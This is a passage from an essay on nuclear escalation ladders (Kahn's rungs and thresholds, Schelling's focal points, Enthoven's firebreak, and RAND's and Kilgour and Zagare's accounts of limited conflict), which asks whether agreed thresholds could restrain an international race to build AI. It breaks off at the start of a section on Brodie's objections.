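# Escalation ladders as a model for graduated AI restraint

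## Rungs, thresholds and firebreaks

An escalation ladder lists the steps by which a conflict can grow worse, from the mildest to the most violent. The best-known example is in *On Escalation* (1965), by the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. According to The Harvard Crimson (1965), its forty-four rungs and six thresholds lead from a crisis that neither side takes seriously to a war in which a nation fires its whole arsenal. Strategists have used such ladders ever since to think about how nuclear powers might threaten and fight each other yet stop short of all-out war.

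Some people ask whether a series of agreed steps could restrain a race between states to build ever more capable AI. Under graduated restraint, rivals agree to stop, or to meet set conditions, at each of several levels. Most of its vocabulary comes from the study of limited war.

### Five terms

A rung is one step in an ordered series of acts or levels, each more dangerous than the one before. In Kahn's text, which Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces, provocatively breaking off diplomatic relations is one rung below putting forces on high alert and two rungs below fighting a large conventional war.

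A threshold is a boundary between rungs that both sides recognise, and crossing it changes what each expects of the other. Much escalation crosses no threshold. The American submarine campaign against Japanese merchant shipping grew from near insignificance until it ruined Japan's economy, but according to *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study, no single action changed the terms of the war. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima did change them, and leaders on both sides saw it as the start of a new phase, although the first firebombing of Tokyo, five months earlier, had caused more death and damage.

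On this account, thresholds exist in the minds of the people fighting, so one side can cross a threshold without knowing it. A threshold that only one side recognizes cannot restrain the other, though crossing it may provoke the side that recognizes it. In 1995, NATO planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target in western Bosnia simply because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles in that conflict as a major escalation.

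Foresters cut firebreaks, strips of bare ground too wide for flames to jump. In strategy, a firebreak is a single wide and obvious threshold, and the standard example is the one between not using nuclear weapons and using them. Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon official in the 1960s, described it as a "qualitative distinction that both combatants can recognize and agree upon". Kahn, who quoted him, thought that no other line in a war already under way was so clear or so easy to define. Both passages appear in a Hudson Institute collection of Kahn's writing. Watts (2013), in *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo*, measures a firebreak's width by how reluctant a country's leaders are to use nuclear weapons, so it can narrow even if the weapons don't change.

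A focal point is an outcome that parties converge on because each expects the other to expect it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) begins with a couple who lose each other in a department store. They can't ask each other where to go, but they will probably meet, because each looks for a place so obvious that the other is bound to think of it too. Schelling tried such puzzles on an informal sample. When he offered a prize to partners who both named heads or both named tails, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails.

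His map experiment is more relevant to limits. Players had to find each other without communicating, using a map that showed one house and many crossroads. The eleven people who chose the house all met. The four who chose a crossroads each chose a different one, so none of them met anyone. A good meeting place has to be both noticeable and the only one of its kind.

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each side keeps, without an outside enforcer, because breaking it would leave that side worse off. The European powers refrained from gas warfare against each other in the Second World War. All of them had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed it. In passages from *Arms and Influence* (1966) that appear in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling argued that the two sides held back because they expected gas in return,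 and that the protocol only gave them a rule they could keep if they chose.

### Lines that both sides can see

Inside a country, a rule can be as fine as its drafters like, because a court can settle whether a car was doing 48 or 52 in a 50 zone. Great powers have no such court. Kahn pointed out in another passage from the Hudson Institute collection that they also have no legislature, and can change the rules between them only through complicated and unreliable bargaining. He concluded that both sides would normally be wise to protect existing thresholds, because a shattered custom rarely comes back.

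The lines should be conspicuous because each side's decision to stop depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose that two rivals would each rather stop somewhere than go on without limit. Each will stop at a given point only if it expects the other to stop there too, and each knows that the other is reasoning the same way. On a smooth scale, no point gives either side a reason to expect that. Schelling imagines a bargainer who has been demanding 60 per cent. The bargainer can come down to 50 and hold there, but at 49 the other side will expect further concessions and wait for them. Similarly, when troops fall back to a river, the enemy will expect them to make a stand there, and an enemy who halts at the far bank does not look bent on taking everything. Such a line is strong when there is no other obvious place to stop.

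Schelling concluded from this that rivals who reach an agreement tacitly, or through patchy negotiation, need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind and not just in degree. "No gas" is such a term, whereas "some gas" would require them to agree on how much, where and against whom.

Open negotiation loosens that requirement somewhat. With enough time, diplomats could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere, and states that wanted to restrain AI might well write numerical limits into a treaty. But Schelling found that people also favour round figures, precedents and natural boundaries in ordinary haggling, where they can talk freely. A written limit must also still work when one side suspects the other of a breach and the two have to judge, without a referee, whether it happened.

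Detection and reply matter here as much as clarity. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a restraint regime probably works only if states believe that others will detect violations and respond to them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between two countries, adds that each country must be credibly able to restart its own programme. Gas nearly met these conditions on its own, since soldiers notice a gas attack and their side can reply in kind. A training run inside a guarded data centre is much easier to hide.

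### AI capability and the missing gap

AI capability rises by degrees and seems to have no gap like the one between conventional and nuclear bombs. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND, expects AI that far exceeds human ability to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps". Capability also rises unevenly, so the same system can stand high on a ladder for one skill and low on a ladder for another. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (the running of finished models), according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Evaluators can't observe capability directly, so they infer it from tests, which can be imprecise for the newest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate by the nonprofit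 METR that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human expert 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Two governments could accept that result and still disagree by a factor of twelve about the model's level. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe capabilities as getting harder to measure. The gradual path is a forecast, and Mazarr grants that a single profound threshold would change the picture if one emerged.

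### What a ladder ranks, and what it is for

The word "ladder" has two uses that are easy to confuse. One is to describe how a conflict can worsen, and Kahn's ladder is mainly of this kind. He called it a "scenario generator" and a "convenient list of the many options" facing a strategist. He wrote that many paths lead from a small crisis to all-out war, and that no crisis has to follow any of them. He thought a lift that stops at the seven floors of a department store would work just as well as an image. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) notes that he warned against treating the ladder as a rigid template. An analyst can draw up such a ladder alone, and its quality depends on how well it covers what might happen. The stages of a disease are a ladder in this sense, because they describe how the illness can progress without any agreement that it will stop at a particular stage.

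"Ladder" can also mean a set of stopping places that rivals agree on, whether by treaty or tacitly. This kind of ladder exists only if both sides know about it, and its value depends on whether they actually stop. Kahn's ladder illustrates the difference between the two meanings. It has forty-four rungs, and he marked six of the forty-three gaps between them as thresholds. Graduated AI restraint needs agreed stopping places, which even a detailed description of rising danger does not supply.

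The Turing test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation illustrates the difference. People had talked about it as a milestone for decades, and OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) recalls that the popular version "went whooshing by" and daily life kept going. The rung was well known, but no rivals had agreed to do anything when AI reached it.

Ladders for AI also differ in what they rank. A development ladder ranks what a company or state builds, and its rungs may be amounts of computation or levels of skill. A compute threshold limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's definition of a capability threshold as a "prespecified level of AI capability" at which the existing safeguards leave meaningfully more risk and the company needs stronger ones. One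 of Anthropic's examples is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes companies' thresholds of this kind as still "largely qualitative and/or capability-based", so two honest readers could disagree about whether a model has reached one.

A response ladder ranks what rivals do about each other's progress. It might run from a diplomatic protest through trade restrictions and covert sabotage of a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal under which states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, belongs on this ladder. Kahn also wrote about hostile acts between states, but his rivals at least shared the nuclear threshold. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) says it is unclear what states'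 red lines on AI are, and leaves open how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be.

Movement on one of these ladders does not always bring movement on the other. A company can train a much stronger model for its customers with no hostile intent, and a government can sabotage a data centre that held no new technology. Steps on the two ladders also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A government can lift sanctions quickly, but engineers who have built a model will still know how to build it. Any scheme of graduated restraint therefore has to specify which response each step in development justifies. Otherwise, one state could mistake another's product launch for the start of an attack.

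### One wide gap or several modest thresholds

If AI has no firebreak, rivals might still agree on several smaller thresholds. These might give some of the stability of one wide gap, or each might restrain them less because another follows it.

Schelling's account of limited war offers support for both answers. In Korea, the 38th parallel was a powerful place to stop, and the narrow "waist" of the peninsula was another. Schelling thought both armies would have understood that an advance to the waist did not necessarily mean an advance beyond it. The waist could have served as a fallback line, the next threshold at which rivals expect to stop if one side crosses the present one. An arrangement with fallback lines might survive the crossing of one of them.

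Yet he also suggested that rivals may respect a limit because, once they break it, they can't be sure of finding another in time. If so, a visible fallback line gives them less reason to hold the present one. The waist of Korea was distinct enough for any soldier to pick out on a map. But levels of AI capability may offer no such obvious choice, much like the crossroads, where four people each chose sensibly and none of them met.

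## Kahn's ladder and later accounts of multiple thresholds

Kahn designed his ladder for a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1960 he had written as though escalation would probably get out of control, according to the British magazine Prospect. Two years later the superpowers came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba and then backed away. This suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation one step at a time, and *On Escalation* lays out those steps.

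### Seven groups and six thresholds

The forty-four rungs form seven groups separated by thresholds. Kahn calls attacks on the superpowers' own territory "central" and attacks meant to set an example "exemplary."

| Rungs | Group | Some of the rungs | Threshold above the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | Unfriendly gestures, solemn declarations | Don't rock the boat |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Show of force, mobilisation, military confrontation | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
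| 10–20 | Intense crises | Large conventional war, nuclear ultimatum, worldwide blockade | No nuclear use |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Nuclear strike as a warning, local nuclear war | Central sanctuary |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Demonstration strike on the enemy's homeland, tit-for-tat reprisals | Central war |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | Attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces | City targeting |
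| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Trading city for city, "spasm" war | None |

A hypothetical crisis over Berlin shows what might stop the rivals at each threshold. In the mid-1960s, the Soviet Union wants Western troops out of West Berlin. Border guards start delaying lorries on the road from West Germany (rung 2), and the US Congress passes a solemn resolution to defend the city (rung 3). Both governments know that a small crisis could grow into a war that neither wants, and that may be enough to keep them from crossing the "don't rock the boat" threshold.

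If it isn't, the Soviet army holds exercises beside the road, the Americans call up reserves, and tanks face each other at a checkpoint (rungs 5 to 9). Few people yet believe that nuclear war will happen. In the text on Baloogan Campaign Wiki, Kahn wrote that nuclear stockpiles seem "unreal and hypothetical" until an intense crisis turns them into a real threat. The second threshold is the point where leaders lose this disbelief, and the shock may push them to bargain. Kahn admitted that the change would probably be gradual, so nobody could say exactly where the threshold lies.

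Beyond it, the armies fight over the road with heavy casualties but without nuclear weapons, as in Korea (rung 12). The third threshold now gives both sides an obvious limit, though it depends partly on how they interpret events. Kahn put "barely nuclear war" at rung 15, below the threshold, because he thought the rivals would presumably accept a stray or unauthorised nuclear shot as an accident.

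Suppose next that NATO is losing on the ground and deliberately explodes one nuclear weapon over a Soviet column as a warning (rung 21). It might then announce what further nuclear use it intends, and what Soviet response it will tolerate without escalating further (rung 22). NATO would be trying to set a new limit in the middle of a war. Both sides could also still keep to an older limit, since neither has struck the other's homeland.

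If one side crosses that line too, it might begin with an explosion over an empty desert (rung 26), and the two sides might go on to trade strikes one for one (rung 31). The fifth threshold separates such exchanges from a war in which commanders can draw on all their country's resources. Kahn thought that commanders would still have reason to spare cities, because a thermonuclear war would be over within a couple of months at most, too soon for factories to matter. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), the Hudson Institute's collection of extracts, includes another reason, which is that the side that strikes first will want the enemy's civilians alive as hostages. Kahn added that a government might bomb cities anyway because nobody had thought the matter through.

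The first two thresholds are changes in what leaders fear, while an outsider could also recognise the nuclear and homeland thresholds. There is less evidence for the higher thresholds. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so everything Kahn wrote about stopping after the first deliberate nuclear strike is conjecture.

### What drives a climb and what restrains it

Kahn's account of escalation starts from the idea that each side in a limited conflict is tempted to escalate, because it could usually win by trying harder if the other did not match its effort. He concluded, in a passage that Wohlstetter reprints, that a side holds back mainly because it fears that its rival will react or overreact, and less because of any harm it would suffer from the step itself. In the Berlin example, closing the road would do the Soviet Union almost no direct harm, and the danger would be in how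 the Americans might respond.

If fear of the reply restrains both sides, the side that seems less afraid has an advantage. Kahn called this a "competition in risk-taking" and described bargaining tactics in which a leader gains by appearing irrational. The historical evidence for such competition is weak, and fits his account of fear better. Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, point out that both superpowers were extremely cautious in the worst crises of the Cold War and seldom tried to frighten each other by committing themselves irrevocably. RAND likewise found that American and Soviet leaders grew wary of manipulating risk and came to rely mainly on avoiding direct confrontation.

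He also thought that rivals could be unequal on some parts of the ladder and equal on others. A side has escalation dominance if it has what Prospect quotes as "marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder". An army that would win any conventional war has escalation dominance on the rungs where wars stay conventional. Its opponent must then choose between losing there and climbing to a region where its odds are better. By 1984 Kahn was setting a more demanding standard, that American nuclear forces should be strong enough for Soviet leaders always to prefer conciliation to further conflict.

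Few states reach that position. RAND concluded from its case studies that attempts to impose dominance more often lead the opponent to escalate in return, by prolonging the fight or looking for a weakness elsewhere. NATO came close to dominance in its 1999 air campaign against Serbia, but only gradually, as one Serbian countermeasure after another failed to weaken the alliance's resolve. A weaker side can sometimes gain the advantage. Adversaries have exploited American reluctance to take casualties in conflicts where the United States had little at stake. RAND also found that dominance is easiest to achieve against a state without nuclear weapons, when controlling escalation matters least. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, told Prospect that dominance leaves the disadvantaged side to decide whether to risk escalating, and the danger is that it will.

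A threshold's strength therefore depends partly on which rival would have the advantage beyond it. A rival that expects to win there has a reason to cross, even if both sides can see the threshold clearly. The threshold is more likely to hold if neither expects to gain by crossing.

Moving down the ladder is a different problem from moving up it because, as Kahn observed, one aggressive party can start a quarrel but an agreement usually takes two. He also warned that de-escalation isn't always friendly. After defeating France in 1940, for example, Hitler avoided provoking the British, hoping they would lose the will to fight on.

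### How firm the order is

In the text on Baloogan Campaign Wiki, Kahn said that the position of some rungs depended heavily on circumstances. He placed breaking off diplomatic relations just above the second threshold because it is a traditional sign that war is near, but he thought the kind of break some right-wing Americans were then demanding might look merely frivolous. He put limited nuclear attacks on population at rung 29 but conceded that, in any crisis of the mid-1960s, they would probably belong much higher.

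A government can also escalate by combining lesser acts. At rung 13, "large compound escalation", it retaliates in a different part of the world while the original crisis is already intense. Each act alone looks fairly low on the ladder, but the conflict as a whole has become much more dangerous.

Georgetown Security Studies Review applied Kahn's ladder to the war in Ukraine and judged it still valid, even though the conflict skipped a few rungs and reached others later than Kahn had modelled. This is only modest support, because a list whose items can come in any order is hard to refute. Even if the ladder describes a war well, that is little evidence that its thresholds stopped anyone. Testing them would require showing that a government wanted to go further and held back because of a threshold.

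### How a threshold wears away

Kahn thought the nuclear threshold would survive one breach better than several. In the extracts that Wohlstetter collected, he predicted that two or three uses of nuclear weapons would weaken the threshold until it was no longer a strong barrier in intense or vital disputes. He expected people to stop believing, gradually or suddenly, that nuclear use was exceptional or immoral.

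Kahn concluded that uncontrolled escalation is more likely at the second, third or later use of nuclear weapons than at the first, which many people feared would set it off. He expected the first use to make governments extraordinarily cautious, particularly if they had reliable control over their forces and understood how to respond in a limited way. Later uses would cause less alarm because governments would have a precedent for them.

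Kahn's argument rests on judgement, since he had no series of nuclear uses to study. He acknowledged that nuclear war was so far outside experience that strategists had to reason about it abstractly. But he did describe a milder case of habituation, in which an act that had once looked like a step up the ladder became routine. The American bomber force kept part of its strength ready for immediate war. In the text on Baloogan Campaign Wiki, Kahn recalled that such readiness would have drawn heavy criticism ten years earlier but by then drew hardly any.

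Kahn also saw risks in leaving a threshold uncrossed for too long. If the West refused to think seriously about nuclear use, its forces might develop weaknesses that tempted the Soviet Union to strike first. He set out the argument that using nuclear weapons to punish an aggressor could make the world more stable, and that each such use would strengthen the lesson. He still called it "extremely shortsighted and imprudent" for the United States to cross the nuclear threshold for strategic or tactical convenience.

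Kahn's general advice to protect existing thresholds covers minor ones as well as the nuclear one. He described how a threshold erodes when it is crossed repeatedly, which is a different danger from having further thresholds above it. He also did not reject limits for being artificial. He wrote that limited war was artificial almost by definition, and that greater artificiality made the inhibitions clearer and perhaps more reliable.

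### When a conflict stops part-way

In *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977), the American political scientist Richard Smoke treated escalation as the crossing of saliencies, a term that goes back to Schelling's work on conspicuous limits. Kilgour and Zagare quote him as saying that a leader who considers crossing one faces a "difficult and often painfully uncertain calculation" about how the enemy may escalate in turn. Under their own strict definition, a physical or psychological barrier is a saliency if both sides know accurately whether anyone has crossed it, and if crossing it substantially escalates the conflict.

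Smoke's cases include the Seven Weeks' War of 1866, in which Prussia defeated Austria. Kilgour and Zagare think the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck attacked because he preferred a limited war to peace and Austria could not make such a war painful enough to deter him. A French threat to defend Austria's integrity kept the war from growing. The threat also helps explain why Bismarck offered generous terms after his decisive victory, against his generals' advice.

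Wars of this kind are easy to explain. Kilgour and Zagare wanted to know whether a conflict could also stop part-way between rivals who both prefer peace to limited conflict and limited conflict to all-out conflict. Their game has a Challenger, a Defender and one saliency. The Challenger either leaves things alone or starts a conflict. The Defender can then concede, reply in kind or escalate across the saliency. After a reply in kind, the Challenger can stop, which leaves a limited conflict, or escalate, in which case the Defender must give in or escalate too. If the Defender escalates first, the Challenger must give in or escalate too.

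They illustrate the game with these payoffs, in which a higher number means a better outcome for that player.

| Outcome | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 60 | 100 |
| Defender concedes at once | 100 | 50 |
| Limited conflict | 40 | 60 if willing to fight at the lower level, otherwise 40 |
| Challenger escalates, Defender gives in | 45 | 20 |
| Defender escalates, Challenger gives in | 20 | 90 |
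| All-out conflict | 25 if willing to fight all-out, otherwise 0 | 30 if willing to fight all-out, otherwise 0 |

When each player knows what the other wants, limited conflict never happens. If the Defender is willing to fight at both levels, the Challenger foresees that a limited conflict would be worth 40 to it, so it keeps the status quo, which is worth 60. If the Defender is unwilling to fight at either level and the Challenger is willing to fight all-out, the Defender would concede immediately. The Challenger foresees this, so it attacks and gets 100.

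A second level can nevertheless protect a weak Defender. Suppose that neither player would fight an all-out conflict and that the Defender would not fight a limited one either. With only the lower level, the Challenger would attack and the Defender would concede. With a higher level available, the Defender can escalate at once, knowing that the Challenger would rather give in, for a payoff of 20, than fight all-out for a payoff of 0. The Challenger foresees this and does not attack. This protection disappears if the Challenger is willing to fight all-out.

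Limited conflicts become possible when the Challenger isn't sure whether the Defender will reply in kind. The Challenger attacks hoping for a concession, meets unexpected resistance, and then has to estimate the chance, *q*, that a Defender who fought at the lower level would also fight at the higher one. For a Challenger willing to fight all-out, escalating is worth 45 if the Defender gives in and 25 if it doesn't, for an expected value of 45 − 20*q*. Stopping is worth 40, so the Challenger stops if *q* is at least one quarter.

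The Challenger must also have had a reason to attack. If *p* is the chance of a reply in kind and the Defender otherwise concedes, attacking is worth 100(1 − *p*) + 40*p* on average. This beats the status quo only if *p* is below two thirds. So, with these payoffs, a conflict starts and then stays limited when the Challenger at first thinks resistance fairly unlikely, but after meeting it sees it as a sign that more may follow. The calculation also assumes that the Defender does not prefer to jump straight to the higher level.

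Kilgour and Zagare see this pattern in Korea in 1950. United Nations forces advanced past the 38th parallel because their commanders thought Chinese intervention unlikely. After China intervened, the American defence secretary, George Marshall, resolved within days to use political, economic and psychological means to limit the war. Kilgour and Zagare read the Cuban crisis similarly, with the Soviet Union surprised by the speed and severity of the American naval blockade.

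The model shows when a conflict can stop part-way, but it can't predict that it will, because every pattern of behaviour that permits a limited conflict coexists with another, equally rational one that rules it out. Limited conflict is impossible in the model if the Defender relies entirely on the threat of all-out war, as the Eisenhower administration did with its policy of massive retaliation, because the Defender then can't signal resolve by replying in kind. The rivals must also agree on whether anyone has crossed the line, and Kilgour and Zagare assume that they do.

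### Crossings that nobody intended

In 2004 the US Air Force ran a war game in which escalation got out of control, surprising both players and controllers. The same thing had happened in other major games over the previous few years, and the Air Force asked RAND to find out why. The resulting study, *Dangerous Thresholds*, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. This definition drops the requirement that both sides recognize the threshold.

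The study distinguishes three kinds of escalation. In deliberate escalation, a government knows that it is crossing a threshold and expects to benefit, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. In inadvertent escalation, a government acts on purpose without realising that it is crossing a threshold for the other side. Accidental escalation results from a mistake or from forces acting against their leaders' wishes. On 24 August 1940, a few German bombers hit London by accident. British aircraft raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

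Each kind of escalation needs a different remedy. Threats of retaliation, or defences that would make an attack pointless, may deter a government from escalating deliberately, but they can't deter one that doesn't know its rival would see its actions as escalation. To prevent that mistake, RAND recommends studying where the enemy's thresholds lie and stating one's own. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the United States warned Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons, both stating a threshold and threatening punishment for crossing it. For accidents, the remedies are training, clear orders and firm control of the forces. These remedies can conflict, because a government that reassures its rival to prevent a misunderstanding may look afraid to fight and so invite a deliberate challenge.

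Historians long assumed that China entered the Korean War because UN troops were approaching the Yalu River on its border. Later research in Chinese records suggests that the threshold was the 38th parallel, much further south. RAND's study classes the UN advance as inadvertent escalation and describes China's warnings as too subtle, whereas Kilgour and Zagare call them unambiguous. If the warnings were clear, the UN command knowingly risked Chinese intervention. If they were too subtle, it crossed the threshold without realizing it, and a plainer warning would have been more useful than a stronger threat of retaliation.

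Governments can find it hard to state their thresholds plainly. In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen argued that a conventional war in Europe might push Moscow towards using nuclear weapons, because NATO planned to attack Soviet radars and missile submarines, and Soviet leaders might conclude that they would soon be defenceless against a nuclear first strike. Soviet leaders could hardly have made this argument themselves without revealing their weakness. A government may also have no settled threshold to announce. RAND doubted that American leaders could know in advance how they would respond to the deliberate destruction of their satellites.

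For these reasons, the study criticizes the ladder image on two grounds. First, rungs have a fixed order, but nobody can say in general whether bombing a city with conventional explosives is more or less extreme than using gas against a military target. Second, people climb ladders on purpose, but escalation can be unintentional. The study instead compares escalation to crossing a steep mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom. Some descent may be necessary to make progress, but it is easy to lose control of it.

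### Whether rivals read the same ladder

A broader criticism is that the ladder works only if both sides read each rung the same way. The historian Beatrice Heuser told Prospect that Cold War experience makes this assumption "very questionable". In the early 1980s Soviet leaders could become convinced that every Western move, however well meant, was a trick. Kevin Tebbit, formerly the senior official at Britain's Ministry of Defence, thought the ladder failed unless the opponent shared one's own idea of rationality. Arms Control Wonk (2009) adds that rational choice might be rare once someone had used a nuclear weapon. Echevarria (2021), in *Herman Kahn and Escalation*, judges that Kahn argued "largely in vain" for seeing escalation as a bargaining process with steps along the way.

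Kahn knew about the problem and drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder, which looked worryingly different from the American one. The criticism is serious for a ladder of agreed stopping places, but it matters little for one that only lists possibilities, because an analyst can draw a ladder for each side and compare them.

But people's understanding of a rung can change. Kahn used to ask American audiences what their president would do if a Soviet strike destroyed New York and nothing else. He recalled in Wohlstetter's collection that around 1960 the overwhelming majority would have chosen a large retaliatory strike without further contact with Moscow. By 1965 almost nobody expected an all-out attack, and most people wanted the president to use the hotline. Kahn attributed the change to five years of public discussion, including fiction. The audiences were American, so their change of mind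 is not evidence of what Soviet leaders believed.

Kahn says little in his book about how rivals might come to share a rung. In *Reconstructing the Ladder*, a prize-winning student essay, Lo, Ng and Lo observe that he never explained how rungs appear or disappear, and they name four influences: geography, military capabilities, public statements and patterns of behaviour. Behaviour alone can be ambiguous. China kept its air force out of much of the fighting in Korea, and again in its conflicts with India in 1962, the Soviet Union in 1969 and Vietnam in 1979. Lo and colleagues argue that this created a recognisable kind of war without air power, but they concede that China may have been hiding the poor state of its air force. An opponent could not easily have told restraint from weakness.

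States also add rungs to get round each other. After terrorists linked to Pakistan attacked the Indian parliament in 2001, India took so long to mobilise that Pakistan had time to prepare. India then developed Cold Start, a doctrine of quick strikes small enough to give Pakistan no excuse for nuclear retaliation. In 2011 Pakistan tested a short-range nuclear missile, the Nasr. According to Lo and colleagues, many observers saw this as an attempt to extend the nuclear threat to those limited strikes. India had added a rung below the nuclear threshold, and Pakistan apparently responded by lowering the threshold, without the two having agreed on a place to stop.

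China and India agreed on a threshold in the Himalayas, where agreements since 1996 have limited the use of firearms along their disputed border. Soldiers have carried guns during clashes there but have fought mainly with their hands or improvised weapons, and sometimes with stones. The terrain helps, because tanks, artillery and aircraft are hard to use at that altitude and few civilians live nearby. Soldiers can also easily tell when the limit has been broken, since both patrols can hear a shot.

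## Why one clear line can hold, and the objections

A ban on shooting is easy to keep track of because a single shot breaks it. Schelling cited the ban on poison gas in the Second World War to explain why all-or-nothing limits like this can survive between enemies who barely communicate.

### From gas to nuclear weapons

Suppose two armies both have gas, and each would rather fight without it than have both sides use it. They can't meet to write a rule, so each has to guess which rule the other would keep. In the passages on Isegoria, Schelling lists some possibilities: gas only against soldiers, gas only for the defending side, gas only in projectiles, or no gas without warning. He thought many such limits might have been fairer than a complete ban because they would have favored one side less. An army expecting an invasion, for instance, might have needed gas far more than its attacker.

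But a fair rule is useless unless the enemy chooses it too. If each army chose at random among those four rules and a complete ban, they would choose the same one only one time in five. Suppose one army settles on "defenders only" and the other on "no gas". If the first gasses an attacking column, it believes it has kept the rule, but the second sees a breach and replies with gas. Schelling feared that one such failure could spoil the chance of agreeing on any limit at all. The complete ban is the focal point because it needs no further detail, and fear of gas in return gives both armies a reason to keep it.

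He applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. If rivals allow ten, there is no clear reason to stop before eleven or twenty. If one side may destroy a uniquely important bridge, it will soon find a second target almost as compelling, and then a third. This leaves room for salami tactics, in which a rival takes a forbidden gain in slices, each too small to be worth punishing. Under a complete ban, even the first small step is clearly a violation.

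The argument depends on the rule being simple, so that both sides guess the same one, and on it marking a difference in kind, so that neither side can go just a little past it. It also assumes that the rivals have little chance to negotiate.

The difference in kind can rest on belief alone. Schelling asked why a one-kiloton nuclear bomb should be so different from the same explosive power dropped as ordinary bombs in a single raid. He answered that it is different, and that everybody knows it. If leaders all expect one another to treat the first nuclear explosion as the start of something much more dangerous, they will be reluctant to cause it, whatever the belief is based on. But Schelling also saw that this belief can be dangerous, because if a nuclear weapon does go off, leaders who expect rapid escalation may help to cause that escalation.

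Governments can create such an expectation without meaning to. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, a RAND memorandum, Brodie (1965) attributed this mostly to reasons that had little to do with a taboo. The stockpile was small, planners underestimated what the bombs would do to bridges, and Washington feared the main Soviet attack was about to come in Europe. Allies, especially Britain, also objected. In a version of his Nobel lecture from Harvard's Weatherhead Center, Schelling did not recall fear of setting a precedent mattering much.

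The Korean War set a precedent for not using nuclear weapons. Schelling argued that if Washington had wanted to be free to use them in later wars, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea even without a military need, just to make them seem ordinary. In a 2008 preface to *Arms and Influence* (1966), he counted five or six wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and didn't use them, including the Soviet Union's defeat in Afghanistan. Some of those governments may have seen no military use for the weapons, so the count doesn't show how often the threshold restrained them.

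### When rivals can talk

Simplicity matters much less when rivals can negotiate openly, because they can compare proposals and revise them instead of guessing. Before the Second World War, Germany, Britain and other countries had accepted a Red Cross code with detailed rules on how to treat prisoners, declare a city open and mark the roof of a hospital. Armies could not have guessed the right marking without an agreement. According to the Isegoria extracts, Schelling found that countries at war with each other followed the code "to a remarkable extent", mainly because they wanted the enemy to do the same. Enemies can evidently keep several detailed rules at once if they agree on them before the fighting starts.

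Schelling complained that talks offer too many possibilities and places to compromise, and that the exact wording can favour one party. He compared them to buying a house, where a standard contract helps by limiting what each side can ask for. He also had doubts about putting the tradition of nuclear non-use into a treaty. According to *Containing the Atom*, an essay on the American official Paul Nitze, he thought this would turn it into "lawyers' business".

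Negotiation reduces the need for a simple line more than it reduces the need for a line that marks a difference in kind. If a treaty sets a limit of ten, a government that wants to go slightly further can still argue that eleven is hardly more, and its rival may hesitate to punish so small an excess. Rivals who negotiated several AI thresholds could do without a single obvious line, but they would have to decide in advance how to treat small breaches.

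### Enthoven's firebreak

Alain Enthoven, the Pentagon official who described the nuclear firebreak as a qualitative distinction, wanted American forces designed around it. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) summarises the views he gave on 4 February to officers who were studying tactical nuclear war. He had concluded that once both sides had comparable battlefield nuclear weapons, the United States would usually lose by using them first, because the region where the armies fought would become "an area of mutual disaster". He thought NATO needed such weapons mainly to deter the Soviet side from using its own, and to fight back if deterrence failed.

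The threshold would hold only if NATO could stop a conventional attack without crossing it. Enthoven thought the alliance had the resources to do so, with more people and more soldiers than the Warsaw Pact and two and a half times the industrial production. He also doubted the common belief that the Soviet army was unbeatable. He estimated that equipping a hundred divisions to American standards would have cost about $15 billion a year, but the Soviet Union was spending the equivalent of $3.6 billion.

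He also wanted separate forces for nuclear and conventional war. He objected to the Davy Crockett, a short-range nuclear weapon, partly because its position near the front suggested that NATO meant to use nuclear weapons from the start. Six days after the meeting, he gave a speech on the firebreak at Loyola University in Los Angeles. Brodie recalled that it drew particular attention.

A less strict rule might have allowed small nuclear weapons and banned large ones. Brodie reports the standard objection that an enemy could mistake the size of an explosion, or deliberately exaggerate it, and then use a larger weapon. Soldiers in battle can tell that a nuclear weapon has gone off more easily than they can tell whether its yield was one kiloton or three.

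### Brodie's objections

Brodie, who had been writing about nuclear strategy since 1946, accepted that nuclear weapons differ in kind from other weapons, and thought it had always been insensitive to call the atomic bomb "just another weapon". But he doubted that the United States should promote the distinction as strongly as the firebreak school wished.

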